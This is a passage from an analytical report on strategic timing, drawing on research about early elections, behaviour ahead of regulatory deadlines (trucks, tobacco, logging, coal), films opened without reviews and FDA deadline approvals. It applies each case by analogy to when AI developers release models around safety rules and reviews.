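Smith explains why calling an early election can hurt one leader more than another. A long record of success protects a government from most of the suspicion that an early election raises. Suppose that a competent government has a 70 percent chance of a good result in any period, an incompetent one has a 30 percent chance, and voters start out thinking that the two are equally likely. After one good period, voters put the chance that the government is competent at 70 percent. If they take an early election to mean that a bad period is coming, they lower that estimate to 50 percent. After three good periods, the same early election would lower it only from 92.7 percent to 84.5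 percent.

To test the theory, Smith used daily data on British parliaments from 1945 to 1999 to estimate the chance that the prime minister would announce an election on any given day. Current growth, unemployment and inflation made no clear difference once the analysis took account of the polls, but future conditions did. An announcement was about three times as likely if unemployment was going to rise by one percentage point over the next six months, and roughly twice as likely if inflation was going to rise by one point over the next three months.

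Smith then compared each government's vote share with its poll rating when the election was announced. Governments tended to lose more support when the election followed a sudden improvement in their prospects than when voters had been expecting an election for months. The time left in the parliament made no significant difference on its own. Voters seemed to react to surprise, and they could expect an election even when it came a year early.

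These results rest on very few elections. The model of future conditions uses nine explanatory variables to account for 13 announcements, and the analysis of lost support covers 13 or 14 elections. Chance could also produce some of the pattern. If a prime minister calls an election after an unusually good poll, the poll probably overstated the government's support, so its vote share is likely to fall short of the poll even if voters infer nothing from the date. Smith acknowledges this problem and notes that it is worst for early elections, which are the ones the theory predicts will backfire. Studies of AI releases face the same problem, because a company that launches right after an exceptional test score will often seem to do worse later, whatever its reasons for the date.

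Governments could also cause a downturn without foreseeing it, by overheating the economy before an election. Smith replies that growth fell further, and inflation and unemployment rose more, after surprise elections. Overheating alone would not produce that difference, but the article describes this result without giving the figures.

### How much the choice of date is worth

Smith's comparison with the polls measures what a government loses by announcing an election. It doesn't show how the government would have done by waiting, which matters more to a prime minister choosing a date.

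Schleiter and Tavits tried to estimate this from 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and mid-2013. Using news reports, election studies and politicians' biographies, they classed 186 elections as regular because they came at or near the end of a term. Another 88 followed a government's collapse or an opposition move. They classed the remaining 44, about one in seven, as opportunistic because the government itself triggered the election and there was evidence that it wanted to exploit its popularity, its good performance or a weak opposition.

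The prime minister's party won an average of 39.0 percent of the vote in opportunistic elections and 31.3 percent in regular ones. Prime ministers stayed in office after 75 percent of the opportunistic elections and 49 percent of the regular ones. But these gaps cannot show how much the timing helped, because governments call early elections when they are already popular.

Schleiter and Tavits used differences between constitutions to separate the two. British prime ministers could dissolve parliament at will until 2011, while Norwegian prime ministers could not. Most countries settled these rules long ago, often after a war or revolution, so the rules are unlikely to depend on how popular the current government is. The researchers scored each prime minister's power from 0 to 10 and used the score to predict how likely an opportunistic election was. They then tested whether the prime minister's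 party did better where the predicted likelihood was higher. This instrumental variable method works only if the power to call elections affects the vote solely by making opportunistic elections more likely.

The estimated gain was 11 percentage points before any adjustments and about 5 after adjusting for the decade, the party's previous vote share and the state of the economy. For Western Europe alone, it was between 2 and 2.25 points.

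A fall this large suggests that part of the first estimate reflected other differences between countries. For example, prime ministers with strong powers may also tend to lead larger parties. Schleiter and Tavits found that the number of parties in parliament did not explain the result, but they could not rule out every such difference. The Western European figure is probably more reliable, because those countries have more in common. Even a gain of 2 points can matter. Schleiter and Belu count eight post-war British elections won by less than 4 points.

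A gain of this kind is compatible with Smith's theory. Thatcher's Conservatives lost about 7 points between the May poll and the June election in 1983, but they might have lost more if they had waited until inflation rose. Similarly, a developer whose launch is met with suspicion may still have done better than if it had waited until after a bad test result.

Some of the advantage comes from preparation. Aaskoven (2019) found that Danish governing parties have a fundraising advantage when they can choose the election date (*Do early elections provide a financial advantage for parties in power?*). Opponents also have less time to prepare. When Jean Chrétien called Canada's 2000 election, the main opposition party had nominated candidates in only 90 of 301 districts, according to research that Schleiter and Belu cite.

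Schleiter and Belu used the British elections from 1950 to 2015 to examine the objection that only competent governments call early elections, and that they would have won on any date. They classed ten of the elections, more than half, as opportunistic. The prime minister's party did 5.9 points better in these ten than in the others, or just under 4 points better after adjusting for its previous result and the economy. Eight of the ten governments had trailed in the polls at some point in the same term, so they would not have won on just any date. Wilson's minority government had lost 20 parliamentary votes in a few months and its approval was slipping when he called the October 1974 election, which gave it a narrow majority.

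Schleiter and Belu also found that voters had widely expected nine of the ten elections, because the term was nearly over or the government had too few seats. Only Wilson's 1970 election was clearly a surprise. This helps to explain how governments could gain from timing even if Smith is right that surprise elections hurt them, but it also means that the British record contains only one clear case of the surprise elections on which the theory depends.

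### Whether voters punish opportunism

Past elections cannot easily show what voters think of opportunism itself, because opportunistic elections nearly always come in good times. In *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism* (2018), Schleiter and Tavits used experiments to hold the good times constant. Between February 2015 and March 2017 they ran four surveys of British adults, each with 1,678 to 2,132 people.

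In the basic version, everyone read about an unnamed country with a growing economy and low unemployment. Some then read that the governing party had called an election two years early because the economy was strong. The others read that parliament's term had ended and a regular election was taking place. Both groups rated how this information would affect their chance of voting for the government, from 1 (much less likely) to 5 (much more likely).

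The early election lowered the average answer by 0.21 in each of the first three surveys. In the fourth, it lowered the answer by 0.16 when the economy was strong and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 when the economic news was mixed. People said they disapproved because they expected the government to perform worse in future or because they thought the early election was unfair.

The penalty was much smaller than the benefit of a good economy. In the first three surveys, people who read about an early election in good times were still more likely to support the government than to oppose it. The government's own supporters were no more forgiving than others. Their average answer fell by 0.24, compared with 0.17 among people who would not normally vote for the party.

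The first survey fits Smith's theory less well in one respect. The penalty was 0.29 for an election one year early and 0.14 for an election two years early. If voters treated earliness as a warning, the penalty should have been larger for the earlier election. However, Smith's British results suggest that how surprising an election is matters more than how early it is, and the survey did not specify how surprising either election was.

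The experiment also made the motive unusually clear, since its text linked the early election to the strong economy. Real voters have to infer the motive, usually with help from opposition parties. An AI company's customers have no official opposition to tell them when a launch date looks convenient, although journalists and rival companies sometimes do.

### Fixed terms and their escape routes

The UK tried to take the choice of election date away from the government with the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which the government said would stop the manipulation of election dates for political advantage. Elections were to take place every five years, but an early one would follow if two thirds of all MPs voted for it, or if the government lost a vote of no confidence and nobody won the confidence of the House of Commons within two weeks. Schleiter (2023) argues that the Act reduced the prime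 minister's freedom to choose the date but never really fixed the term.

Theresa May used the second exception in April 2017, when her Conservatives led the polls by about 20 points. The Commons approved an early election by 522 votes to 13, with Labour voting in favour. The two-thirds rule could protect the opposition only if the opposition was willing to refuse an election, which is awkward for a party that has been demanding a change of government.

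May then lost her majority. Persaud and Furnham (2017) saw this as confirming Smith's theory, but also blamed an uninspiring campaign. The Conservative vote share was more than five points higher than in 2015, and the party lost seats because Labour's share rose by even more. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters had read the early election as a warning.

Boris Johnson, who led a minority government, failed three times in September and October 2019 to get the two-thirds majority needed for an early election. His government then proposed a special law, the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019, which needed only a simple majority and set the election for 12 December. He won a majority of 80. The 2011 Act still delayed the election, because Johnson had first asked for one on 15 October and had to wait until enough opposition members agreed. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act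 in 2022 and restored the old system, in which the prime minister can request an election at any time within a five-year limit.

Canada's fixed-date law had a more obvious gap, because it expressly preserved the governor general's power to dissolve parliament, which the governor general by convention uses when the prime minister asks. Stephen Harper's government passed the law in 2007, setting elections for October every four years, starting in 2009. Harper asked for a dissolution in September 2008, a year before the first fixed date. His Conservatives gained seats but again fell short of a majority, and a federal court rejected a claim that the early election was illegal. Of the six federal elections from 2008 to 2025, only those of 2015 and 2019 took place on the scheduled date.

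Schleiter still concludes that fixed and semi-fixed terms make early elections less common and reduce the advantage governments get from timing. If Schleiter and Belu's estimate for Britain is right, a law that really stopped governments from choosing the date would reduce the governing party's vote share by just under 4 percentage points. But Schleiter also warns that such laws may encourage governments to manipulate the economy, since they know exactly when it has to look good.

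A Swedish government can call an early election, but the winner serves only until the next regular one, so the government has little to gain from picking a good moment. Britain and Canada restricted the choice of date but still rewarded a well-timed victory with more time in office, and their leaders kept looking for exceptions. Anyone setting fixed release or review calendars for AI would face a similar choice between restricting the date and reducing the reward for good timing.

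### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

The election studies are good evidence that people use control over a date when they have it. British prime ministers had almost complete freedom to choose election dates and timed more than half of their elections for advantage. Researchers can be fairly confident about the motives because many of the politicians later described them in memoirs, although these can be self-serving. John Major, for example, wrote that he delayed the 1997 election because he knew the economy was improving, but he was also far behind in the polls. Developers have at least as much freedom and private information, so it would be surprising if they never did the same, but this doesn't show why a company chose any particular date.

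Rivals have more control over timing in AI than in elections. When a government calls an election, every other party has to compete on the same day, even if it isn't ready. After a developer's surprise launch, its rivals can respond a week later or keep working for another three months, so catching them unprepared is probably a smaller and shorter-lived advantage. Because only the government can set the election date, its behaviour also reveals very little about races in which each company fears that another will launch first.

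Developers also release models much more often than governments hold elections. A prime minister who misjudges the date may lose years in office, while a developer that releases several models a year can try again within months. In Kayser's model, opportunistic elections become less likely as holding office becomes more valuable. By the same reasoning, developers should be more willing than prime ministers to take risks with timing, because they have less to lose from each release.

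Frequent releases also give customers a record to judge. In Smith's example, three good periods protected a government from most of the suspicion that an early election caused. A developer with several trouble-free launches could probably hurry the next one without losing much trust. If so, customers would be least suspicious of the developers with the best reputations, even when they had a private reason to rush.

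Many buyers may not care why a company chose a release date. Some voters in the surveys objected because they thought an early election was unfair, but few customers would think a company owes its rivals advance notice. Voters also have to live with their choice for years, which gives them a reason to ask what the government knows. A software developer who can switch models in minutes has less need to ask, while a hospital or government department about to sign a long contract is much closer to the voter's position.

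## Evidence from other industries facing a dated rule

Like a trucking firm, cigarette maker or landowner that knows a rule is coming, an AI company can't choose when the rule starts to apply, but it can act before then. Economists have measured what people and firms in those other industries did between a rule's announcement and its application. Nobody can observe how many trucks firms would have bought, or how many trees landowners would have cut, without the rule, so each result depends on what the researchers used as a comparison.

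### Trucks bought ahead of emission standards

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that cut the limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy-truck engines by at least 90 percent each, starting with the 2007 model year. The EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a truck in the early years and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. A firm that would need a new truck in late 2007 could avoid these costs by buying one a few months early.

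*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) compares monthly US sales of the largest trucks with the sales expected from oil prices, economic output, the season and the year. It dates the change to July 2007. Firms bought 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks a month than expected in the seven months before that date, and 4,700 to 5,200 fewer in the seven months after. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month over the whole period, so the early purchases came to roughly two months of normal sales.

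The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Canada adopted the same standards at the same time, Mexico followed a year later, and car buyers respond to different pressures, so none of them is a suitable comparison. Oil prices also rose by 66 percent in 2007, which makes the rule's effect hard to separate from that of fuel costs. The estimated surge also depends on how long the rule is assumed to have affected sales. It is about 2,200 trucks a month assuming five months on either side of the deadline, and about 7,400 a month assuming six.

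The close match between the surge and the slump is also weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical model gives each calendar year its own average, so unexplained sales within a year must cancel out, and 11 of the 14 months fall in 2007. A steady fall in demand during that year would also have looked like a surge followed by a slump.

Other estimates vary widely. The car and truck dealers' association NADA cites an industry survey that put the early purchases at 104,077 trucks, more than three times as many. A study by the consultancy ERM (2022), which took cars and light trucks as its comparison, found that employment in truck manufacturing did not rise and fall around the engine rules of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014. But employment can stay level while sales jump, because factories can use overtime.

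The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accepts in its account of the ERM study, *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot Air*, that sales rose strongly before 2007, but it finds no statistically clear drop afterwards. It suggests that firms were catching up on investment they had postponed after the recession of the early 2000s. If buyers had merely bought earlier than planned, sales should have dropped afterwards. So the rise seems real, but it is uncertain how much of it the rule caused.

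Results for other deadlines are mixed. Lam and Bausell (*Strategic Behaviors toward Environmental Regulation*, 2007) found that US and Canadian truck production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before an earlier standard took effect in 2002. They did not check for a slump afterwards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong effect on sales in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that 2007 was different because its standards cost the most and relied on technology that many trucking firms had never used and did not trust.

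### Tobacco products and the March 2011 deadline

The US Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. A manufacturer could get a new product approved by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, meaning that it had the same characteristics or that its differences raised no new public health questions. According to FDA (2011), a product launched after 15 February 2007 and before 22 March 2011 could stay on sale during the review if its manufacturer filed a report by 22 March 2011. A product that missed that date had to stay off the market until the FDA approved it.

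The reports to the FDA were far more concentrated in time than the truck sales. The agency received 26 between the Act's passage and February 2011 and 3,491 in March 2011, according to Notice & Comment (2015), a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. By the deadline it had received nearly 3,600, almost all of them in the last few days, according to FDA (2018). The agency received just over 2,500 in the following seven years.

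GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, gives a lower count of 3,165 reports before the deadline. It counts 623 in the roughly 21 months after, or about 29 a month. On either count, the surge is so large that comparing it with the months before and after is enough to show it.

However, these are counts of reports, and a company could have filed in March 2011 for a cigarette it had launched in 2008. Companies gained nothing by filing early, and the FDA published its guidance on what to file only about eleven weeks before the deadline. Many reports also concerned minor changes to existing products. The FDA gives the example of cigarettes whose only difference was paper that met fire safety standards, a change that manufacturers may have made for unrelated reasons.

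Notice & Comment nevertheless states that tobacco companies tried to get as many products as possible onto the market by the deadline. The FDA reserved the option to review a product again if it had reason to think the product had not been on sale in time. But only launch dates could show how many products companies rushed out, so the filings are strong evidence that companies respond to a deadline and much weaker evidence that they moved their launches.

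Manufacturers that met the deadline gained a lot of time. GAO found that the FDA took more than a year and a half to finish even its initial checks of most reports. By March 2018 the agency had cleared 107 of the products filed in time and ordered 84 off the market, while manufacturers had withdrawn 847 reports. The FDA then stopped reviewing about 1,500 others that it considered less risky and left them on sale. It had authorized 601 of the more than 2,500 products filed after the deadline, or about one in four.

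The law set no time limit on this provisional permission, which lasted until the FDA decided. An AI rule that let models stay available during a government review would create the same incentive, and many last-minute filings would lengthen the review for everyone.

### Logging before the woodpeckers arrive

Landowners in North Carolina faced a restriction with no fixed date. The US Endangered Species Act forbids damaging an endangered species' habitat, but it restricts an owner's use of the land only once the animals live there. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in pines that are usually more than 70 years old. Under the 1985 guidelines, an owner whose land held a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest. Estimates of the timber income lost by protecting 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. An owner without woodpeckers could legally cut the trees before any arrived.

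Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out when this pays. The owner should cut early if

(chance that birds arrive) × (chance that officials find them) × (income lost to the restriction) > cost of cutting early.

Multiplying made-up figures of 20 percent, 50 percent and $100,000 gives $10,000. An owner who would lose less than that by cutting early should do so, even though the birds will probably never come.

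The researchers tested this on 1,199 privately owned forest plots that government surveyors visited in the mid-1980s and again around 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, adjusting for the trees' age, species and value and the quality of the land. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being logged between the surveys. The chance was 50.9 percent for a stand with 171 colonies that close, the average for the area where the birds were most common. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few.

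Lueck and Michael think the three-year drop in the average cutting age more likely came from large changes by a few owners than from a small change by every owner. If one owner in ten cut trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by the same three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40 to avoid attracting more woodpeckers. Similarly, the average effect across the AI industry could be small even if one developer rushed a release by months.

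Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine to avoid the law. The main weakness is that woodpeckers don't choose where to live at random. The densest colonies were in five counties of the Sandhills region, so anything else that encouraged logging there, such as a nearby sawmill, could produce the same pattern. Lueck and Michael had no data on distance to mills. The effect was also smaller and statistically insignificant when they counted only colonies within five miles, although those birds should have worried owners most. They suggest the law may already have stopped some of the closest owners from logging.

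Two other cases involve a more definite announcement. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners rushed to drain wetlands in early 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter rules, and developed 15 to 20 times as much in a few months as in a normal year. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found that owners of land likely to fall under habitat protection developed it about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Land in the protected area also lost value when officials published the habitat map, which is consistent with owners expecting the restrictions to be costly.

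Such responses can make a rule more expensive as well as less effective. Bošković and Nøstbakken (2018) studied changes to the boundaries of land-use rules and estimated that anticipation of these changes raised the policy's cost to society by a quarter.

### Coal plants that did not burn more

The best-designed of these studies found little sign of a rush. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law creating the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. Its first phase began on 1 January 1995 and covered the older, dirtier plants. According to a theory called the "green paradox", a delay between passing a limit and enforcing it can backfire. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later sell more of it now, so the price falls and power plants burn more coal before the limit takes effect. The owners of high-sulfur mines have the most to lose,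 so the extra coal should also be dirtier.

In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) tested each step using monthly coal deliveries to US power plants from 1986 to 1994. They compared plants in the first phase with other plants in the same states, most of which already had to meet federal sulfur limits. The two groups' coal purchases had moved in parallel before the announcement, so a later difference would be fairly good evidence of an effect.

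Spot prices for coal, which plants pay when they buy without a long-term contract, were about 9 percent lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40 percent. This part of the study has no comparison group, and the size of the price fall depends on the years chosen. It is about 14 cents per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) for 1990–92, but only about 6 cents for 1991–94, the full period between the law's signing and its start, judging by the yearly figures. The researchers attribute the later recovery in prices to a long miners' strike in 1993.

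The first-phase plants as a whole did not buy more coal in response to lower prices. Only those that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases, by about 14 to 17 percent compared with the other first-phase plants. From 1991 onwards, the coal that first-phase plants bought on the spot market was cleaner by roughly 5 to 7 percent relative to the comparison plants. It became cleaner still in states where the plants' owners had to get a compliance plan approved in advance.

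Di Maria and colleagues explain why most plants didn't take advantage of the lower price. Many already ran close to full capacity, and four years was too short to recover the cost of expanding an old plant. Most coal also arrived under contracts that lasted about ten years. The null result is imprecise, though, as the margins of error for 1991 and 1992 would allow for a rise in coal purchases of 10 percent or more.

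These plants prepared for the rule before it applied. An AI company that expects to need a published safety report by January may similarly write its first one in October, as practice. A study of early releases alone would miss this early preparation, which makes the rule more effective.

### Old plants that outlast the deadline

Exempting existing equipment from a new rule can affect behaviour for decades. The US government first limited sulfur dioxide from new coal plants under a 1970 law, and from 1977 it also required the newest plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the gas from their exhaust. Most older plants faced only loose state limits. According to research that Di Maria and colleagues cite, owners therefore kept their old boilers running longer, and pollution fell more slowly than lawmakers had hoped.

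A related program, New Source Review, requires a permit and modern pollution controls for a new plant or a major change to an old one. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite it as another case in which stricter rules for new equipment led owners to keep old equipment longer. Because major changes also trigger the requirements, an owner can have a reason not to improve or replace an old plant.

In 1995, 25 years after the first law, the Acid Rain Program still had to bring 263 previously unregulated generating units under federal limits. Each had emitted at least 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu in 1985, more than twice the 1.2 pounds that the first federal standard allowed a new plant. Coal plants last for decades anyway, so this count alone doesn't show how many units would have closed sooner without the exemption.

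When a rule makes new cars more expensive, drivers keep their old ones longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht's 1982 work on car emission standards. Purchases made before the rule takes effect can partly offset it. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's theory, a surge of new trucks before the deadline lowers freight rates, and firms scrap their oldest and dirtiest trucks because those trucks no longer make money. The trucks bought early are dirtier than those sold after the deadline but may be cleaner than the ones they replace, so pollution could rise or fall overall.

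Similarly, whether a rushed AI release does harm depends on what users would have used instead. If it replaces an older model with weaker safeguards, it might reduce the risk for a while.

### When the response is large

The cases differ in how much people gained and gave up by acting early, how sure they were of the rule, and how long the advantage lasted.

| Case | Gain from acting early | Cost of acting early | Certainty of the rule | How long the gain could last | Response |
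|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 2011 | Sales during the review | Low for a report; unknown for a launch | Date set by a 2009 law | Seven years or more | 3,491 reports in one month |
| Trucks, 2007 | $7,000–$10,000 per truck, by industry estimates | Paying for a truck some months sooner | Adopted six years ahead | Life of the truck | Sales up by about 30 percent for seven months |
| Logging, 1984–90 | $30,000–$200,000 per colony | Low for commercial owners | Depended on birds arriving | Decades, until the new trees grew old | Chance of logging up from 44 to 51 percent |
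| Coal, 1990–94 | Coal about 9 percent cheaper | High at full capacity or under contract | Law signed four years ahead | Four years | No clear overall rise |

Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, because the conditions tend to occur together. Researchers may also prefer to study deadlines where they already suspect a rush. The comparison is still useful for judging which AI rules are most likely to affect release dates.

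**The size of the saving.** Firms responded most where missing the date meant keeping a product off the market until an agency approved it. Among the truck standards, the most expensive one produced the clearest surge in early buying. A rule can even encourage buyers to wait. An industry analyst quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* says firms did not buy early before the 2014 fuel economy rules because the new trucks saved about 2,900 gallons of fuel a year and cost only about $6,000 more.

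Most AI rules so far resemble the cheaper truck standards, since they require reports that leading developers largely publish already. A mandatory review that delayed release would cost developers far more. If a finished model loses about 7 percent of its value each week it waits, the rate described earlier, and the market isn't growing, a 30-day delay costs about a quarter of its first-year revenue. For a model that would have earned $100 million, that is more than $25 million, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Developers would therefore have a much stronger reason to release a model before a mandatory review took effect than before a reporting rule did.

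Industries differ in how easily they can change their timing around a rule's date. Filing a report in the last week before the date takes almost no extra effort, and a commercial forest owner loses little by cutting pines a few years early. A coal plant already running at full capacity could not burn much more coal. AI developers are somewhere in between. They can't speed up a training run much, but they can release an earlier saved version of the model or shorten the final tests.

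Because a limited preview can count as deployment under SB 53, a developer racing a deadline might need only one real customer by that date and could launch publicly later. The FDA's doubts about some tobacco products suggest that regulators might not accept such a minimal release.

How hard it is to move a release also affects how closely releases would cluster before a deadline. The deadline model described earlier predicted a spike in the last day or two before a cut-off, which fits the tobacco filings. Truck purchases were spread over months, perhaps because buyers worried that manufacturers would run out of trucks. AI developers need enough computing capacity to serve new customers, so releases brought forward to beat a rule might also be spread out, over weeks.

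Doubt about whether a rule will take effect on schedule can reduce early buying, as happened with the US truck standards due in 2027. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Is the Largest Truck Prebuy Ever on the Horizon?* (2022) reported a forecast of heavy buying before the standards took effect. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering them, and Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) predicted a smaller rush as a result. Lockridge's *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (2026) reported that by January 2026 some firms were considering a small round of early purchases. New tariffs on trucks were also possible, so doubt about the rules was probably not the only influence.

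The EU's last-minute postponement of its high-risk duties gave AI companies similar reasons for doubt. But uncertainty doesn't always prevent a response. North Carolina landowners cut trees and drained wetlands before they knew whether any restriction would apply to them, because they had little to lose by acting and might lose the chance if they waited. A developer could reason the same way about a bill that may never pass, if it would lose little by hurrying a release.

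**The length of the exemption.** An exempt truck or boiler benefits its owner for as long as it runs, and the owner can choose to run it longer. Developers are unlikely to keep old frontier models in service the way owners kept old power plants running. The EU's two-year exemption can outlast the model, and keeping the model available for longer wouldn't help the developer much, because most customers will have moved to newer ones.

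Products built on these models may last much longer. A company may keep software that screens job applicants or assesses loans for many years, and the EU exempts private companies' high-risk systems launched before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. If replacing the underlying model counted as a significant change, a supplier could have a reason to keep an outdated model in an exempt product, much as plant owners had reasons to leave old boilers unchanged. Suppliers of hiring and credit software are therefore more likely to rush before December 2027, as happened with trucks, than frontier developers were before August 2025.

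## Evidence from launches before reviews, review deadlines and races to publish

Rules usually have a published date, but safety results and rivals' launches don't, so researchers can't study timing around them by counting trucks or tobacco filings before a known deadline. The closest evidence comes from studios that release films before critics can review them, drug regulators who must decide by a set date, and scientists who race to publish first.

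### Films that open without reviews

Studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, so that reviews are out by opening day. Sometimes they refuse, and people buy tickets to these "cold openings" without knowing what critics think. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 percent higher US box-office revenue.

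*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios opened 163 of them cold. Most of these were bad, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100, and they earned about $25 million each, far less than the others. The researchers therefore adjusted for critics' scores, fans' ratings, budget, advertising, number of theaters, stars and genre. The table shows how much more a cold-opened film earned than a similar reviewed film, for the 1,303 films with known budgets.

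| Period | Films opened cold | Extra revenue, first weekend | Extra revenue, whole US run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 43 of 778 | 6% (not significant) | 13% (not significant) |
| 2006–2009 | 93 of 525 | 35% | 47% |
| 2000–2009 | 136 of 1,303 | 23% | 34% |

Studios choose which films to open cold, so the missing reviews may not explain all of these gains. When Brown and colleagues compared cold-opened films only with films that seemed about equally likely to be opened cold, the gain for the whole decade was between a third and a half, but there was still no clear gain before 2006. They also considered whether studios might open bad films cold when unusually good trailers would sell tickets anyway. If so, studios should advertise these films heavily and the advertising should pay off, but cold-opened films with large advertising budgets did worse than expected. However, advertising spending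 is only a rough guide to how good a trailer is.

### What audiences infer from silence

The disclosure theory described earlier predicts that buyers will treat silence as bad news, so only sellers with the very worst products will stay silent. Films should suit this theory well because everyone knows that a studio has seen its own film, so it can't claim that it doesn't yet know how good the film is. If moviegoers treated silence as bad news, releasing a film without showing it to critics first would bring in no extra money.

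Many moviegoers seem not to have inferred that films withheld from critics before release were likely to be worse. Fans rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of similar quality, which suggests they had expected better. The revenue gain was also weaker outside the United States, especially in Mexico, where films usually open after the American reviews are out. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, covering 856 films, found a 15 percent gain at US theaters but none in foreign markets or DVD sales.

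The same draft estimated that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead. Someone who thinks no steps ahead assumes that an unreviewed film is average. Someone who thinks one step ahead realises that studios would then hide every below-average film from critics, but doesn't reach the full theory's conclusion that an unreviewed film deserves the worst possible score.

The revenue figures fit this explanation less well in one respect. The gain for cold-opened films was larger over the whole run than in the first weekend, so it must have been larger still after that weekend. Under this explanation, it should have faded by then, because critics' scores were available by the Monday after opening. Perhaps few people look for a review that comes out late. These films may also have had some appeal that the data don't capture.

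Before 2006, studios released few films without first showing them to critics, even though about half of all films are below average. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios had overestimated how suspicious audiences would be, then noticed that films released without reviews often did fine, and learned this faster than moviegoers learned to be suspicious. AI developers could learn the same way. If most of them publish their safety results today, that may be partly because they haven't yet discovered how little customers would mind if they stopped.

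AI customers have less reason than moviegoers to be suspicious of missing reviews or test results, because a developer can believably say that testing is unfinished. But hiding a weakness usually helps an AI developer for a shorter part of the product's life. Outsiders start testing a new model as soon as they can use it, and they often publish results within days. If a model's revenue falls by 7 percent a week, the rate used earlier, it earns only about 7 percent of its first-year revenue in its first week. Judging by the averages in the 2013 article, films withheld from critics before release took nearly half of their US revenue in the first weekend, compared with 30 percent for reviewed films.

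This comparison works best for weaknesses that anyone can test for. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise, so independent results may take much longer. Even quick results come too late for a company that signs a one-year contract in launch week.

Independent reviewers sometimes delay bad reviews too. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, describes a study of more than 30,000 film reviews and nearly 33,000 video game reviews from 2011 to 2014. It found that when media outlets disliked a film, they tended to publish their reviews one to three days late. An AI testing firm that depends on developers for early access might be tempted to delay negative findings in the same way.

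### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can also affect the reviewer. Since 1992, US drug companies have helped pay for reviews of their products, and in return the FDA has committed to deciding on most applications by a set date. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before this date. Drugs approved in the two months before it were also more likely to have serious safety problems later.

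The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed, corrected them, added more recent data and reached the same conclusion, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. Of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later left the market or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires. Of the other 226 drugs, 5 percent did. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent, so the ratio fell from nearly five to one to three to one. Carpenter also said that the FDA's own records contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

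These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with serious problems in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap this large between the percentages would rarely arise by chance. But if errors in the records had put three of those 13 drugs in the wrong group, the corrected difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Even if the figures are right, the cause is uncertain. Reviewers may have rushed, or they may have approved the straightforward drugs early and spent all their time on the doubtful ones, which would cause more problems later however carefully the FDA reviewed them. The 226 other drugs include both quick approvals and some that came after the deadline, so the overall percentages can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it, since both groups probably include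 many difficult cases.

Drug problems also take years to appear. A study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Reviewers get into trouble immediately for missing a deadline but may not hear for a decade about a side effect they missed. Carpenter and colleagues could follow the drugs approved in 2005 for only about three years, so the true rates are probably higher in both groups.

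Reviewers of AI models could face similar pressure. The US executive order gives government reviewers at most 30 days of early access, so a small team with several models to examine may have to leave some tests out. A company's own safety staff are in a similar position if managers have already announced the launch date. But the FDA has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it, while the executive order gives reviewers no such power, so a developer can release a model even if they run out of time to test it.

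The drug study is also about how regulators use their time, and the companies didn't choose the approval dates. If many AI models came out on the thirty-first day after a government review began, that would mostly reflect the length of the review. To find out whether developers timed their releases, a researcher would need to know when they submitted their models and whether they chose a time when reviewers were busy.

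### Racing to publish a protein's structure

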